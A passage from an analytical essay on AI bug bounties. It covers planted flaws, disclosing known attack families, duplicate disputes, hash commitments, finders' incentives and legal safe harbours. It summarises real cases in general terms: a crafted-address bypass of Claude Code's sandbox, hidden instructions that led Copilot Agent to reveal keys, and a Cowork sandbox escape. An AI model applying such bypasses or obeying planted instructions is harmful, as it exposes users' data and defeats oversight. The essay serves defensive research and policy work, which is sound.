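| Invitee searches if his cost is below | $1,210 | $2,220 |
| Chance of finding the real flaw, if it exists | 12% | 21% |
| Expected payments | $290 | $990 |
| Developer's expected gain | $880 | $1,110 |

Everyone who searches finds the planted flaw, and about $630 of the $990 goes to its finders. The prizes in the table differ slightly from the paper's printed prizes of $2,860 and $2,140, which attract a few too many searchers and give the developer about $1,090.

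Without a planted flaw, the developer could get the same result by promising about $9,400 for the real one. Its expected payments would again be $990, so planting a flaw doesn't save money on average. It does let a developer with a limited budget promise a smaller prize, which it is more likely to have to pay.

Gersbach and colleagues suggest other uses for a planted flaw. Staff could first read the reports from people who found it, and estimate the number of participants from the number of finders. The developer could publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed record, before the search and open it afterwards to show that it had already planted the flaw.

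Gersbach and colleagues designed the scheme for ordinary software and did not test it on AI models. For a chatbot, the safest planted weakness would probably be one that exposes something worthless. The developer could tell the model to keep a meaningless code word secret and leave one way to extract it. An attacker who extracted the word would gain nothing, whereas a deliberate gap in the safeguards against biological weapons could be disastrous.

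A planted weakness should be easy to remove if it is in a filter or in the model's instructions, since the developer can delete the rule that created it. If the developer trained the weakness into the model, removing it would take more training, and it would be hard to show that nothing remained. Planting the weakness only in a separate copy for invited participants would be safer. The developer could then test whether any real jailbreaks they found also work on the public model.

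Making the weakness representative is harder. The theory assumes that one search can uncover both flaws, as when a programmer reads a file that contains two mistakes. But a jailbreaker might extract the code word, collect the prize and never try the biological questions. The developer could make this less likely by making both tasks require the same methods, but a weakness that everyone finds is unlikely to resemble a universal jailbreak that almost nobody finds. A weakness that is harder to find would be better evidence of how thoroughly people had searched, but it would do less to attract them.

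## What changes when the developer knows more than the searchers?

Besides any flaw it has planted, a developer usually knows many things about its model that searchers don't. Its staff test the model before release, can read the prompts that outsiders send to a hosted model, and know which repairs are under way. An outsider knows only their own attempts and whatever others have published. The table lists likely effects of keeping this knowledge secret, though nobody appears to have measured them on AI models.

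| What the developer knows | Effect of secrecy on outside search | What disclosure would tell attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws its staff have found | People find them again and may earn nothing | Where the model is weak until the repair |
| Attacks that failed | People repeat them | Which attacks to avoid |
| Fixes in preparation | People work on weaknesses that will soon disappear | Which attacks to use quickly |
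| The design of the safeguards | People can't tell what stopped them, so each search is less productive | What they have to get past |
| Other people's reports | People can't tell that they are late | Which flaws are within reach |

Keeping a system's design secret can greatly reduce the amount of search. Someone who receives a refusal may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer, and may spend days rewording a prompt when the wording wasn't the problem. In the free-entry example, a bounty of $25,600 attracts 23 people who each have a 10% chance of success. If secrecy halves that chance, only about ten people join, and the chance that anyone finds the flaw falls from 90% to 40%. The main argument for secrecy is that it also slows attackers.

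### Ten attack families, four already known

Suppose a model has ten attack families, each with one flaw that anyone who searches there will find. The developer already knows about four of the flaws. Six searchers each pick a family at random, so the chance that nobody picks a particular family is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Each of the six unknown flaws therefore has a 47% chance of being found, and the searchers find 2.8 of them on average.

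| What the developer tells the searchers | New flaws found | Searches that find a known flaw | Searches that repeat another searcher's new find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Which four families to skip | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Which one family to search | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |

The list of families to skip frees 2.4 searches, but the searchers find only 1.2 more new flaws because six people now share six families instead of ten and repeat one another more often.

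Attackers can read the list as well. Suppose an attack through any of these flaws would do $500,000 of damage, and each unknown flaw has a one-in-five chance of leading to an attack. Finding a new flaw is then worth $100,000, and the extra flaws found with the list are worth about $118,000. But the list does more harm than good if it raises the chance of an attack on each known flaw by more than about six percentage points before the developer repairs the flaw. The risk is smaller if the developer will finish the repairs tomorrow than if it needs months to retrain the model.

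### Naming a category without giving details

Knowing which families of flaws to skip is enough for searchers but not for attackers, who need to know how an attack works. Suppose publishing a full description of each known flaw raises the chance of an attack on it by 15 percentage points, while publishing only the name of its family raises the chance by three. Either disclosure brings a benefit of $118,000. The full descriptions cause $300,000 of expected damage, so publishing them is worse than publishing nothing. The family names cause $60,000 of expected damage, so publishing only those is better than full disclosure or silence.

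Naming the closed families works only if searchers can recognise a family from its name and the planned fix will close nearly all of it. With the figures above, naming the four families does more harm than good if more than about 31% of them contain a second flaw that the fix will miss and that anyone searching there would have noticed. A developer therefore takes a much larger risk by declaring all role-play jailbreaks closed than by naming a single narrow trick.

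Anthropic makes a partial disclosure of this kind by warning that it is already fixing ways around Claude Code's permission prompt. GitHub publishes a list of findings it will not pay for. According to Help Net Security, GitHub closes reports in those categories as "Not Applicable", which can damage the sender's reputation on HackerOne. Yet the reports inundating GitHub's staff in May 2026 included some that the list already ruled out, so some people evidently ignore such lists. If only three of the six searchers in the example read the list, the six find 3.5 new flaws on average instead of 4.0.

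In an invited bounty, the developer can assign each searcher one of the six open families. The searchers then find all six new flaws, and each learns only that their own family is open. An attacker who joined under a false name would learn very little about the four unfixed flaws.

### When a developer says that it already knew

Under the first-report rule, a developer doesn't have to pay for a flaw that its own staff found first. The finder usually can't see the developer's records, so a dishonest developer can avoid paying by claiming that it already knew about the flaw. An honest developer that makes the same claim may have no way to prove it.

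Suppose the developer in the free-entry example falsely rejects 30% of winning reports. As long as nobody suspects this, the developer saves about $6,900 per flaw. Once searchers expect false rejections, the $25,600 bounty is worth about $17,900 to them, so 13 people search instead of 23, and the chance of finding the flaw drops from 90% to 73%. If the developer bears all the harm from the flaw, it is about $7,100 worse off than if it had been honest and searchers had trusted it.

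An honest developer that searchers wrongly suspect does even worse. It pays every bounty in full but attracts only 13 people, which leaves it about $12,700 worse off than if searchers had trusted it. Honest developers therefore have a strong reason to make their claims checkable.

Bug hunters do have such suspicions. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24. Too many reports being marked as duplicates ranked among the five most serious of 16 challenges. Slow responses and unsatisfactory decisions ranked highest.

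Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's assessment of a report, usually about whether the flaw qualified, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate, or whether they could publish it. Five thought companies might trick hunters to avoid paying. Six linked duplicates to companies taking too long to repair flaws, which suggests they believed the flaws really had been reported before.

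These figures show that distrust exists, but not how often it is justified, because Akgul and colleagues had no access to the companies' records. The counts also don't measure how common these views are, because each interview covered only some of the topics. The participants were hunting flaws in ordinary software. Hunters may find it even harder to judge a decision about a jailbreak, because people can disagree about whether two jailbreaks are the same.

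### Disputes over AI products

In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan reported a way around Claude Code's network sandbox, which is meant to let the agent connect only to approved sites. A specially written address could make the filter treat an attacker's site as approved. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the company said it had put the fix in a public code repository on 27 March and shipped it on 31 March, three days before the report.

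In this case, outsiders could check the claim. In The Register's *Even Claude agrees*, Guan said he didn't dispute the timeline, but objected that Anthropic had issued no security advisory and had not mentioned the repair in its list of changes. Such a notice might have saved him from reporting the flaw, and would have warned users that their sandbox had not been working. A developer that changes a filter on its own servers leaves no public record for outsiders to check, so when it rejects a jailbreak as already known, the person who reported it has much less evidence for judging that claim.

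Guan and other researchers also found that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Agent reveal secret access keys. According to ThreatCluster, GitHub first called this a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, but it paid $500 in March. SecurityWeek reports that GitHub still classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. GitHub evidently found the report useful even though it considered the weakness known.

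Anthropic and Google also paid bounties for reports of the same type of attack on their own tools. Neither they nor Microsoft, which owns GitHub, published an advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Other researchers could therefore have kept looking for a weakness that all three companies knew about.

Outsiders can judge some grounds for rejection themselves, but "we already knew" depends on evidence that only the developer has. In March 2026, for example, the security company Armadin reported a way out of the sandbox in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work. Anthropic replied four days later that the report did not qualify, because the attacker would already need to be running code on the victim's computer (SiliconANGLE, *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes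 risk*, 2026).

### Proving when the developer knew

The sealed records proposed for planted flaws could also show when a developer learned of a real one. The developer writes down the flaw, including a working attack, and adds a long random string. It runs the text through a hash function to get a short code, then publishes the code with a date. If a finder later reports the flaw, the developer shows the finder the original text. Anyone with that text can recompute the code and confirm that it matches.

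Without the random string, people could guess short descriptions and test whether their codes match the published one. If the developer publishes a separate code for each flaw, outsiders learn how many it has recorded and when. It can hide the number by combining many records into one code that still lets it reveal a single record.

Anthropic already uses this technique for flaws that its models find in other people's software. It publishes a ledger of codes for findings it has reported or plans to report, so that people can check the details later. Applying the technique to known flaws in its own models would be a small technical step.

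A matching code proves only that the text existed on the stated date, not that it describes the finder's flaw or that the developer had confirmed the flaw. A dishonest developer could record a vague sentence such as "role-play sometimes works", or have an AI model produce thousands of untested guesses. Anthropic counted 37,966 candidate findings in outside software, of which external security firms had reviewed 6,376. If a developer could reject reports because of unreviewed candidates, finders would lose payment for flaws that nobody had yet confirmed. Requiring each record to contain a working attack and the results of repeated trials would prevent most of these problems.

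The parties still have to agree on whether two reports describe the same flaw. In *Preventing the growing costs of repeat and duplicate bug bounty submissions*, Barlow (2025) reports that the bounty platform Intigriti recommends the test described earlier, whether one fix would resolve both reports. A jailbreaker could apply this test to a hosted model without seeing any records. If his attack still works as often after the developer announces its fix, the developer was wrong to call it a duplicate. If the attack stops working, that is weaker evidence that it was a duplicate, because the developer may have quietly used his report to write a broader fix.

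### Letting someone else decide

An outside reviewer can compare the finder's report with the developer's records without showing those records to the finder. This is more convincing than the developer's word if the reviewer sees the original records and the developer can't add to them afterwards. Dated codes would meet the second condition. But more people then learn about unfixed flaws, and one of them might leak the information or be hacked.

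Bounty platforms already do some of this work. Five of the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed had good experiences with platform reviewers, and one said the reviewers made it easier to trust decisions he disagreed with, such as a ruling that a report was a duplicate. Opinions of mediation, in which the platform tries to settle a dispute, were worse, with eight interviewees negative and five positive. Four thought platforms favour the companies that pay them. Platforms also generally can't overrule the company. Akgul and colleagues suggest publishing regular reports on mediation outcomes and insuring hunters against companies that refuse to accept the result.

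The finder may still know very little about the decision. Cantina, another bounty platform, does not show researchers the original report that theirs supposedly duplicates. Rao explains in *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree* that a researcher who disagrees needs new proof, such as a different root cause or attack path. The researcher therefore has to show how their report differs from one they can't read. Four people interviewed by Akgul and colleagues said they felt reassured when a company added them to the original report, even without payment. Adding researchers reveals little to them, since they have already found the flaw, although the report may include another person's methods.

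AI can speed up the comparison but does not make it independent. HackerOne, which sells a tool for this, reports in *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* that the tool reduced the median time for checking a report from 94 seconds to 62 and suggested at least one possible duplicate for 92% of reports. The company puts the accuracy of the suggestions at 80–95%, so a human reviewer still has to catch the mistakes. Such a tool also can't find a match in the developer's internal records unless the developer has entered them.

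### Paying for flaws the developer already knows

A developer could instead pay for every valid flaw that no other outsider has reported, whether or not its own staff knew about it. This wouldn't prove when the developer learned of the flaw, but it would remove the developer's reason to lie about the timing. Paying also reveals no more than rejecting the report as a duplicate, which already confirms that the flaw is real.

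Paying for known flaws as well as new ones need not cost the developer more. In the example with ten attack families, six searchers who know nothing about the developer's records find 4.7 different flaws on average, including 1.9 that the developer already knows. Paying $10,000 for each new flaw costs $28,100 on average. Paying $6,000 for each different flaw, known or new, costs the same and gives each searcher a better chance of earning something. As long as the developer keeps its list secret, refusing to pay for known flaws can't steer random searchers away from them.

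But real searchers can often guess what the developer knows. Someone who expects no payment for obvious flaws will look for less obvious ones, and a flat payment weakens that incentive. An employee could also pass a known flaw to a friend to report. The developer could still save money by falsely claiming that another outsider had reported the flaw first, though a platform that records when each report arrived could expose that lie more easily than a lie about the developer's internal work.

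### Checking for duplicates before submission

Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, offers a tool that reviews a draft report before the researcher submits it. The tool comments on the proof and the claimed impact, and rates the risk that the report is a duplicate. Researchers can revise a draft and rerun the review as many times as they like. A duplicate warning could save them from finishing the report and the triage team from reading it, but by then the researcher has already spent time searching.

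The rating doesn't prove that anyone has reported the flaw, or when. If the tool compares drafts only with public reports, it reveals no secrets but misses the unpublished flaws that matter most to the finder. If it also compares them with private reports, people can use it to discover what others have found. Because reviews are unlimited, someone could easily submit a draft about each of the ten families and learn which ones already had reports, without finding any flaws.

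Requiring a working attack before giving a duplicate-risk rating would stop people from submitting guesses to learn what others have reported. Immunefi's sample review rates the duplicate risk as low even though the draft lacks a test, so the tool may not have this requirement. For a hosted model, the developer could run the attack automatically and compare it with private reports only if it worked. An attacker would then have to find the flaw before learning whether anyone else had reported it.

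### Should developers publish failed attacks?

Most attempts to break a model fail, and the developer of a hosted model can see nearly all of them. In the earlier example, two people have each spent a week on role-play without success, which leaves a 37% chance that the flaw is in role-play and a 63% chance that it is in rare languages. If both continue with role-play, they have a 28% chance of finding it in the second week. If the developer published both failures and both people switched to rare languages, their chance would be 47%.

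Searchers have little reason to publish failures themselves. In the model by Akcigit and Liu, described earlier, firms strictly prefer to hide a dead end whenever the alternative project has any value. Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki also note in *Rewarding Failure* that firms cannot easily profit from sharing failed research.

Akcigit and Liu propose a third party that collects payments from firms in advance and rewards them for revealing dead ends. With the right payments, firms join willingly, report dead ends immediately, and choose projects as efficiently as a single planner with all their information would. A developer that already sees the failed attempts could publish a summary of them without paying anyone. If people run the model on their own computers, the developer can't see their attempts and would have to pay for reports, and many people would send worthless failures to collect the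 money. A failed jailbreak is also weaker evidence than a dead end in Akcigit and Liu's model, which proves that a project cannot succeed.

Unlike a rival firm, the developer doesn't gain when searchers waste their time. In the free-entry model, it pays for the wasted searches through the bounty, so it has a reason to share a list of attacks that have already failed. But attackers can use the list too. If it makes attackers and defenders both search twice as fast, defenders are no more likely to find the flaw first.

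### When bad news stops useful search

News of other people's failures can also make searchers give up too soon. In the two-round contest described earlier, both people stop searching once they know that both have failed, because another search costs $1,000 and has about an 8% chance of finding the jailbreak and winning the $11,000 prize. That search would still be worthwhile for society if finding the jailbreak is worth more than about $12,000 to it.

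In Akcigit and Liu's model, by contrast, firms give up too early because they can't see what their rivals have learned. Full information would prevent this error, so the result supports publishing failures. The case against publishing them depends on the prize being well below the social value of the discovery.

Publishing failures is most useful when searchers have somewhere else to look. Searchers who learn that role-play attacks have failed might try rare languages instead, but if their only alternative is to stop, the news may reduce the chance of finding the flaw. A developer could offset this discouragement by raising the bounty when it announces that many people have failed.

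The news is also more informative about some searchers' chances than others'. A thousand failures by newcomers are weak evidence that a specialist would fail. Anthropic's invited bounty produced no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, yet a participant in the public challenge that followed found one within a week. The two programmes set different tasks, but the first result did not mean that further search was hopeless.

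### Keeping outside testers independent

The developer may also have reason to tell outsiders nothing, at least at first. Its list reflects its own idea of where the model is weak, and outsiders are most valuable where that idea is wrong. If staff believe they have tested rare languages thoroughly, outsiders who hear this will probably look elsewhere, and a mistake in those tests may go unnoticed. Assignments have the same problem. In the example with ten families, assigned searchers find all six new flaws only because the developer has divided the possible attacks correctly. If there were an eleventh family that nobody at the company had thought of, no one would be assigned to search it.

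Secrecy also preserves the overlap that a developer needs to estimate how many flaws remain. In the same example, the developer knows four flawed families, and uninformed outsiders find 4.7 on average, including 1.9 of those four. The capture-recapture formula gives 4 × 4.7 / 1.9, or about ten flawed families, which is the true number. If the outsiders skip the four known families, the overlap is zero and the formula gives no answer. However, the estimate would be very imprecise with so few flaws, and secrecy reduces new discoveries by an average of 1.2.

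A developer can get some of both benefits by giving the list to only half of the searchers. Three informed and three uninformed people find 3.5 new flaws on average, and the uninformed half still checks the developer's own testing. In a longer programme, everyone could start without the list and receive it after a few weeks. The developer would have their independent findings by then, and the searchers could spend the rest of their time looking for flaws nobody had found.

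## What makes finders report, share or withhold what they find?

Outside search helps a developer only if finders pass on what they learn. Someone who finds a working jailbreak has at least six options.

| Choice | What the finder may gain | What the finder risks | Who else learns of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report it now | The bounty for the flaw as it stands | Rejection as a duplicate or known issue | The developer |
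| Hold it and improve it | A larger bounty | A rival's report, or a fix | Nobody |
| Publish it | Reputation | The bounty, and perhaps the account | Everyone, including attackers |
| Tell other searchers | Help with finishing the attack | One of them reporting it alone | A few people |
| Sell it | A price above the bounty | Legal trouble, depending on the buyer | The buyer |
| Do nothing | No more work and no exposure | Very little | Nobody, until someone rediscovers it |

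### When waiting pays more than reporting

Suppose waiting would raise a finder's payment by a fraction g, but a rival reports first with probability h and leaves him with nothing. Waiting pays on average if

(1 − h)(1 + g) > 1

A finder with a jailbreak worth $20,000 today might make it worth $30,000 by spending another week getting it to answer more questions, so g is 0.5. If h, the chance that someone else reports it first, is 0.2, the finder can expect $24,000 from waiting. If h is 0.4, the finder can expect only $18,000 and should report now. The break-even value of h is one in three.

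That chance depends on how many others are searching. If each rival has a 5% chance of finding and reporting the same jailbreak during the week, the finder expects to earn about $20,950 by waiting when he has seven rivals. With eight, he expects about $19,900, which is low enough that he reports at once.

Parallel search can thus waste effort while speeding up reporting. If there is a 10% chance that attackers will use the jailbreak that week and do $500,000 of damage, the delay costs other people up to $50,000 on average, while the finder with seven rivals gains $950 from it. Adding an eighth rival, whose search costs $1,000, would be worthwhile even if its only effect were to make the finder report immediately. A ninth would not speed up the report any further.

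The finder has to guess how many rivals he has, and Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement keeps participants from revealing who else has joined. If he believes he has three rivals when he has 20, he will wait, and his expected payment will fall to about $10,800. A developer could prevent this mistake by announcing the number of participants.

Raising a bounty can also encourage people to wait. OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biological jailbreak to $50,000 in July 2026. Anyone who had found one in June and foreseen the increase would have gained by holding it, unless they thought they were more likely than not to lose it to a rival or a fix. If a developer predictably raises bounties as flaws become scarcer, as suggested in an earlier section, people will learn to wait for the next increase. Paying recent finders the higher rate as well would remove that incentive.

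A developer could also pay $20,000 for the jailbreak immediately and promise the finder another $10,000 for improving it within two weeks. The finder would then have no reason to delay the first report, but would need access to an unpatched copy of the model to keep working on the jailbreak.

### Why searchers keep partial findings to themselves

Two searchers may each hold half of a jailbreak. One can get a request past the filter on what users write, and the other can get an answer past the filter on what the model produces. Working separately, each has a 20% chance of finding the missing half in a week, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. With a $30,000 bounty, each expects $5,400. If they combined their work, they would certainly succeed and could split the bounty, taking $15,000 each.

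But whoever speaks first gives the other person everything needed to claim the whole bounty. Sharing is worth the risk only if he thinks the other is more than 36% likely to honour the deal. Strangers may not trust each other that much, and the first-report rule doesn't protect them, since the bounty goes to whoever submits the finished attack. Anthropic's rules also forbid finders to discuss an unfixed flaw with other researchers.

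A developer could record partial findings with a date and pay part of the bounty if a later report relies on them. Finders could then reveal what they had without losing their claim to it. It is less clear that this protection would lead to more discoveries, because it might also discourage others from building on the first finding.

### An experiment on protecting early discoveries

Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025), in *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, tested this kind of protection with a treasure hunt. Players saw a board of hexagons, 5% of which hid treasures in clusters of three. The first treasure found in a cluster was worth 320 and the other two were worth 80 each. In each round, players learned their search cost, which varied from 5 to 35, and decided whether to open a hexagon or skip the round. They could see each other's successful searches but not the failed ones.

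Of the 154 participants, 120 played in groups of four and 34 played alone. In half of the groups, whoever found the first treasure in a cluster gained the exclusive right to search the hexagons around it, while in the other half everyone could search them. Nobody told the players the odds beforehand, but the games were long enough for players to learn them.

Protection did not lead to a statistically significant increase in searching for first treasures, although in theory it should have, because the finder could also collect the other two. When no cluster was partly open, players searched in 60% of turns with protection and 53% without it. Cutting the first treasure's value to 260 for some of the solo players also made no significant difference. Lampert and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency to give rare rewards too little weight when learning from experience.

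Protection reduced searches for the remaining treasures by about ten percentage points, a statistically significant effect. Groups also needed fewer searches per treasure, about seven with protection and 8.4 without it, because fewer people looked for a treasure that someone else was about to take. Protection did little to encourage the first discovery, so the benefit came from people searching elsewhere.

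Secret bounties provide only part of this arrangement. Until the developer repairs a flaw or someone publishes it, its finder is often the only outsider who can use it to look for related flaws. But nobody warns other searchers away from the area, so they can still waste time there. The temporary exclusive rights described earlier would add this warning, at the risk of giving attackers a hint.

Protection saved about a sixth of the searches per treasure, but the game had no attackers. If criminals were also looking for variants of the first jailbreak, the extra searching done without protection could be worth more.

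### Selling a flaw to someone else

A finder who distrusts the developer may look for another buyer. Sales (2018), in *Privatizing Cybersecurity*, argues that the legal market in which researchers sell flaws to software vendors has high transaction costs and low prices. In the earlier example, the developer falsely rejects 30% of winning reports, so a $25,600 bounty is worth only about $17,900 to a finder, and a reliable buyer could outbid the developer with $18,000.

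Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, compare two kinds of intermediary. A public one, such as the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), receives reports from volunteers and warns all users. A private one pays finders and shares what it learns with its clients. They find that the market does worse when people would have reported flaws voluntarily. They also find that a monopoly intermediary always has an incentive to misuse the information, which almost always makes society worse off. A publicly funded intermediary does better in their analysis.

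An intermediary that sells subscribers warnings about flaws has an incentive to leak those flaws to attackers. Suppose an attack would cost a company $10,000 and has a 20% chance of happening. A warning that prevents it is worth $2,000. If the intermediary lets attackers learn of the flaw and the chance rises to 80%, the same warning is worth $8,000. Subscribers stay safe, but everyone else faces the higher risk of attack.

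This business fits prompt injections better than jailbreaks. A company that learns of a new injection can cut off its AI agent's access to email until the developer fixes the flaw. The people whom a biological jailbreak might harm have no similar protection, because only the developer can change a hosted model. An honest intermediary would therefore have few clients for jailbreaks besides the developer.

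Criminals might still pay, but a jailbreak for a hosted model is a risky purchase. Each use sends the prompt to the developer, whose staff may notice it and block it for every buyer. A software exploit, by contrast, can keep working for years on computers whose owners never install the fix. Jailbreaks for downloadable models last longer, but buyers need them less because they can often retrain such a model to remove its safeguards. These are inferences from how the products work, and they are little help in estimating what a determined buyer would pay for a rare jailbreak of the strongest model.

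### Should AI-found flaws stay secret?

In spring 2026, maintainers of open-source software argued on the oss-security mailing list about how long to keep reported flaws secret. Jeremy Stanley had questioned the value of such embargoes for flaws found with language models. He worried that other people might find the same flaws independently, and that AI companies might train their models on prompts about a secret flaw and so help other users find it. He added that his projects already limited embargoes to 90 days but were struggling to handle so many reports.

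Other maintainers had seen bugs rediscovered. Clemens Lang, of Red Hat's cryptography team, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issue while it was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, received duplicate reports in the few days it took to merge a fix. Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, concluded that embargoes now harm security, because they leave users exposed to anyone else who finds the same problem. He releases fixes without waiting and leaves unneeded details out of their descriptions.

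ROI AI, the security company that had doubted duplicates were common, called making reports public "careless". It argued that publicity helps attackers and puts maintainers under time pressure, but accepted that maintainers could work on a fix in public without revealing sensitive details. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that the effort of keeping a secret can delay the repair and achieves nothing if an attacker has already run the same tool. Another participant, replying to Tarreau, objected that people who build products on the software can easily miss quiet fixes.

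Which side is right depends on how fast attackers rediscover flaws and how much secrecy slows the repair. Suppose a public repair takes five days and attackers have a 10% chance of exploiting the flaw each day. They then have a 41% chance of exploiting it before the repair is finished. Under an embargo, the repair would take 30 days.

- If attackers have a 0.5% chance each day of finding the secret flaw, they succeed 14% of the time, and the embargo is better.
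- If AI tools raise that chance to 3%, they succeed 60% of the time, and public repair is better.

The two approaches are equally safe if attackers have about a 1.7% chance of finding the flaw each day. But if developers could keep the flaw secret and still repair it in five days, even the higher rate would give attackers only a 14% chance of finding it in that time, and ROI AI would be right. Nobody in the discussion offered a measured rate, and the duplicates they described came from people who report flaws, not from attackers.

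The Linux kernel's developers chose to handle bugs found with AI publicly. On 3 May, Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed a section on AI-assisted reports under which clearly trivial and publicly discoverable flaws would go straight to public lists. Two weeks later, Torvalds called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). The rules in the kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now require anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public because, in the maintainers' experience, several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day.

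However, under the rules, finders should not publish a reproducer (the code or instructions that trigger the bug). They should mention that they have one and let maintainers ask for it privately. This is close to what ROI AI accepted, and the reasoning is the same as for naming an attack family without describing the attack. For bugs that are still secret, the kernel team normally delays a finished fix by at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

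If several people find the same bug on the same day, a finder has almost no reason to wait before reporting it. When waiting carries a 90% chance of losing the payment to another finder, taking time to improve a report is worthwhile only if it raises the payment more than tenfold.

The case for handling flaws publicly is weaker for hosted AI models, because secrecy does little harm when the developer can repair a safeguard for everyone within a day. Secrecy does more harm if the repair takes months of retraining, or if other developers' models have the same weakness and their staff don't know about it.

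### Legal risk and account bans

Some finders stay silent because reporting would reveal that they broke the rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe how developers' terms of service prohibit jailbreaks and similar tests, even by researchers who want to help. A developer can close a researcher's account or sue. In the United States, it might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under copyright law that bans getting around technical protections.

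Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist repeatedly lost access to Midjourney without warning while studying whether its image generator copied existing works. The evidence comes largely from conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, so it can't show how common suspensions are. It also leaves out people who avoided such research because of the risk.

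Even a small risk of a ban can outweigh the reward for reporting. If a researcher's account is worth $20,000 to his future work and he thinks reporting a jailbreak carries a 2% chance of losing it, reporting has an expected cost of $400. That is enough to keep him quiet if no bounty covers the jailbreak. If he has a 10% chance of receiving a bounty, removing the risk of a ban is worth as much to him as adding $4,000 to the bounty, and it costs the developer much less.

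The risk also affects where people search. According to Longpre and colleagues, most independent testing in early 2024 concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run without an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. Some researchers chose less sensitive topics, and some shared their results only with close contacts. Fear of punishment can therefore increase duplicated search on some models and leave others searched too little.

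Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments, which they call safe harbours. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and gives up the right to decide alone who acted in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and offers an independent appeal. Universities or other outside bodies could approve researchers in advance. But a developer's promise can't prevent a criminal prosecution, and the developer needs a way to stop attackers from posing as researchers.

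AI developers have only partly adopted legal protections for safety research. OpenAI extended its protection to some model safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) still described none of seven major developers as offering comprehensive protection. HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard AI safe harbour in January, under which companies promise not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims. It applies only to companies that adopt it and to AI systems they own or control.

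Government policy leaves a similar gap. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). A test for biased answers, for example, may not count as security research.

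Vendors whose disclosure policies mention AI flaws are more likely to offer finders legal protection. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found 48 with such policies. About 67% of those policies contained a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the policies that didn't mention AI. But 36% of all the vendors had no public reporting channel, and of the 11 mentions of jailbreaks in the policies, only three treated them as eligible. Many finders would therefore have nowhere to report a jailbreak, or no prospect of payment.

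### Flaws that affect several developers

An attack on one model often works on others, as the agent contests showed, so the finder has to decide whom to tell. Reporting to every developer takes more time and means following different rules at each company. A non-disclosure agreement with the first developer may also prevent the finder from warning the rest.

Companies' responses to reports can be discouraging. Piao and colleagues describe researchers who found that invisible characters in a text could disrupt several companies' commercial language systems. The researchers received little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

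Each developer ignores the benefit to its rivals, so it has reason to pay too little for such a report. In the free-entry example, suppose that finding the flaw is worth $20,000 to each of five developers. A search still costs $1,000 and succeeds one time in ten.

| Arrangement | Total bounty | Searchers | Chance of finding the flaw | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer pays and tells nobody | $13,900 | 7 | 50% | $3,000 |
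| One developer pays and tells the others | $13,900 | 7 | 50% | $43,000 |
| Each developer sets its own bounty | $17,300 | 12 | 70% | $58,000 |
| The five agree on a joint bounty | $25,600 | 23 | 90% | $67,000 |

Most of the improvement comes from passing on the report, which costs almost nothing. A developer may still refuse to share it if it gains customers when a rival's model fails. If each of the five developers sets its own bounty and the finder can collect them all, each offers only about $3,500 because it counts on the others to attract searchers. With a joint bounty, each would pay about $5,100 when someone finds the flaw, and all five would be better off.

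This calculation assumes that sending five reports takes the finder no more work than sending one. With only $3,500 available from each developer, a few hours of paperwork or a dispute over novelty could make the last reports not worth sending. Those developers would then remain exposed even though the finder had told their competitors about the flaw.

A shared channel would let the finder send one report to every affected developer. Piao and colleagues cite calls for standard report forms and for relays that would pass reports along the AI supply chain. The channel would also need a common safe harbour, because HackerOne's safe harbour protects researchers only when they are testing the systems of companies that have adopted it. Someone who tries a jailbreak on five models to find out which developers to warn may have permission to test only one of them.

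Companies that distribute Linux coordinate repairs through a private list, linux-distros. The list's embargo starts when someone first posts the flaw, whether or not a fix exists, while the kernel team's starts when a fix is ready. The kernel team therefore asks finders not to contact the list until maintainers have accepted a fix. AI developers would face a similar timing problem if one could block a jailbreak in a day and another had to retrain its model. Publishing after the first repair would expose the slower developer, but waiting for the last would leave more time for a leak. If each of five developers had a 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%.
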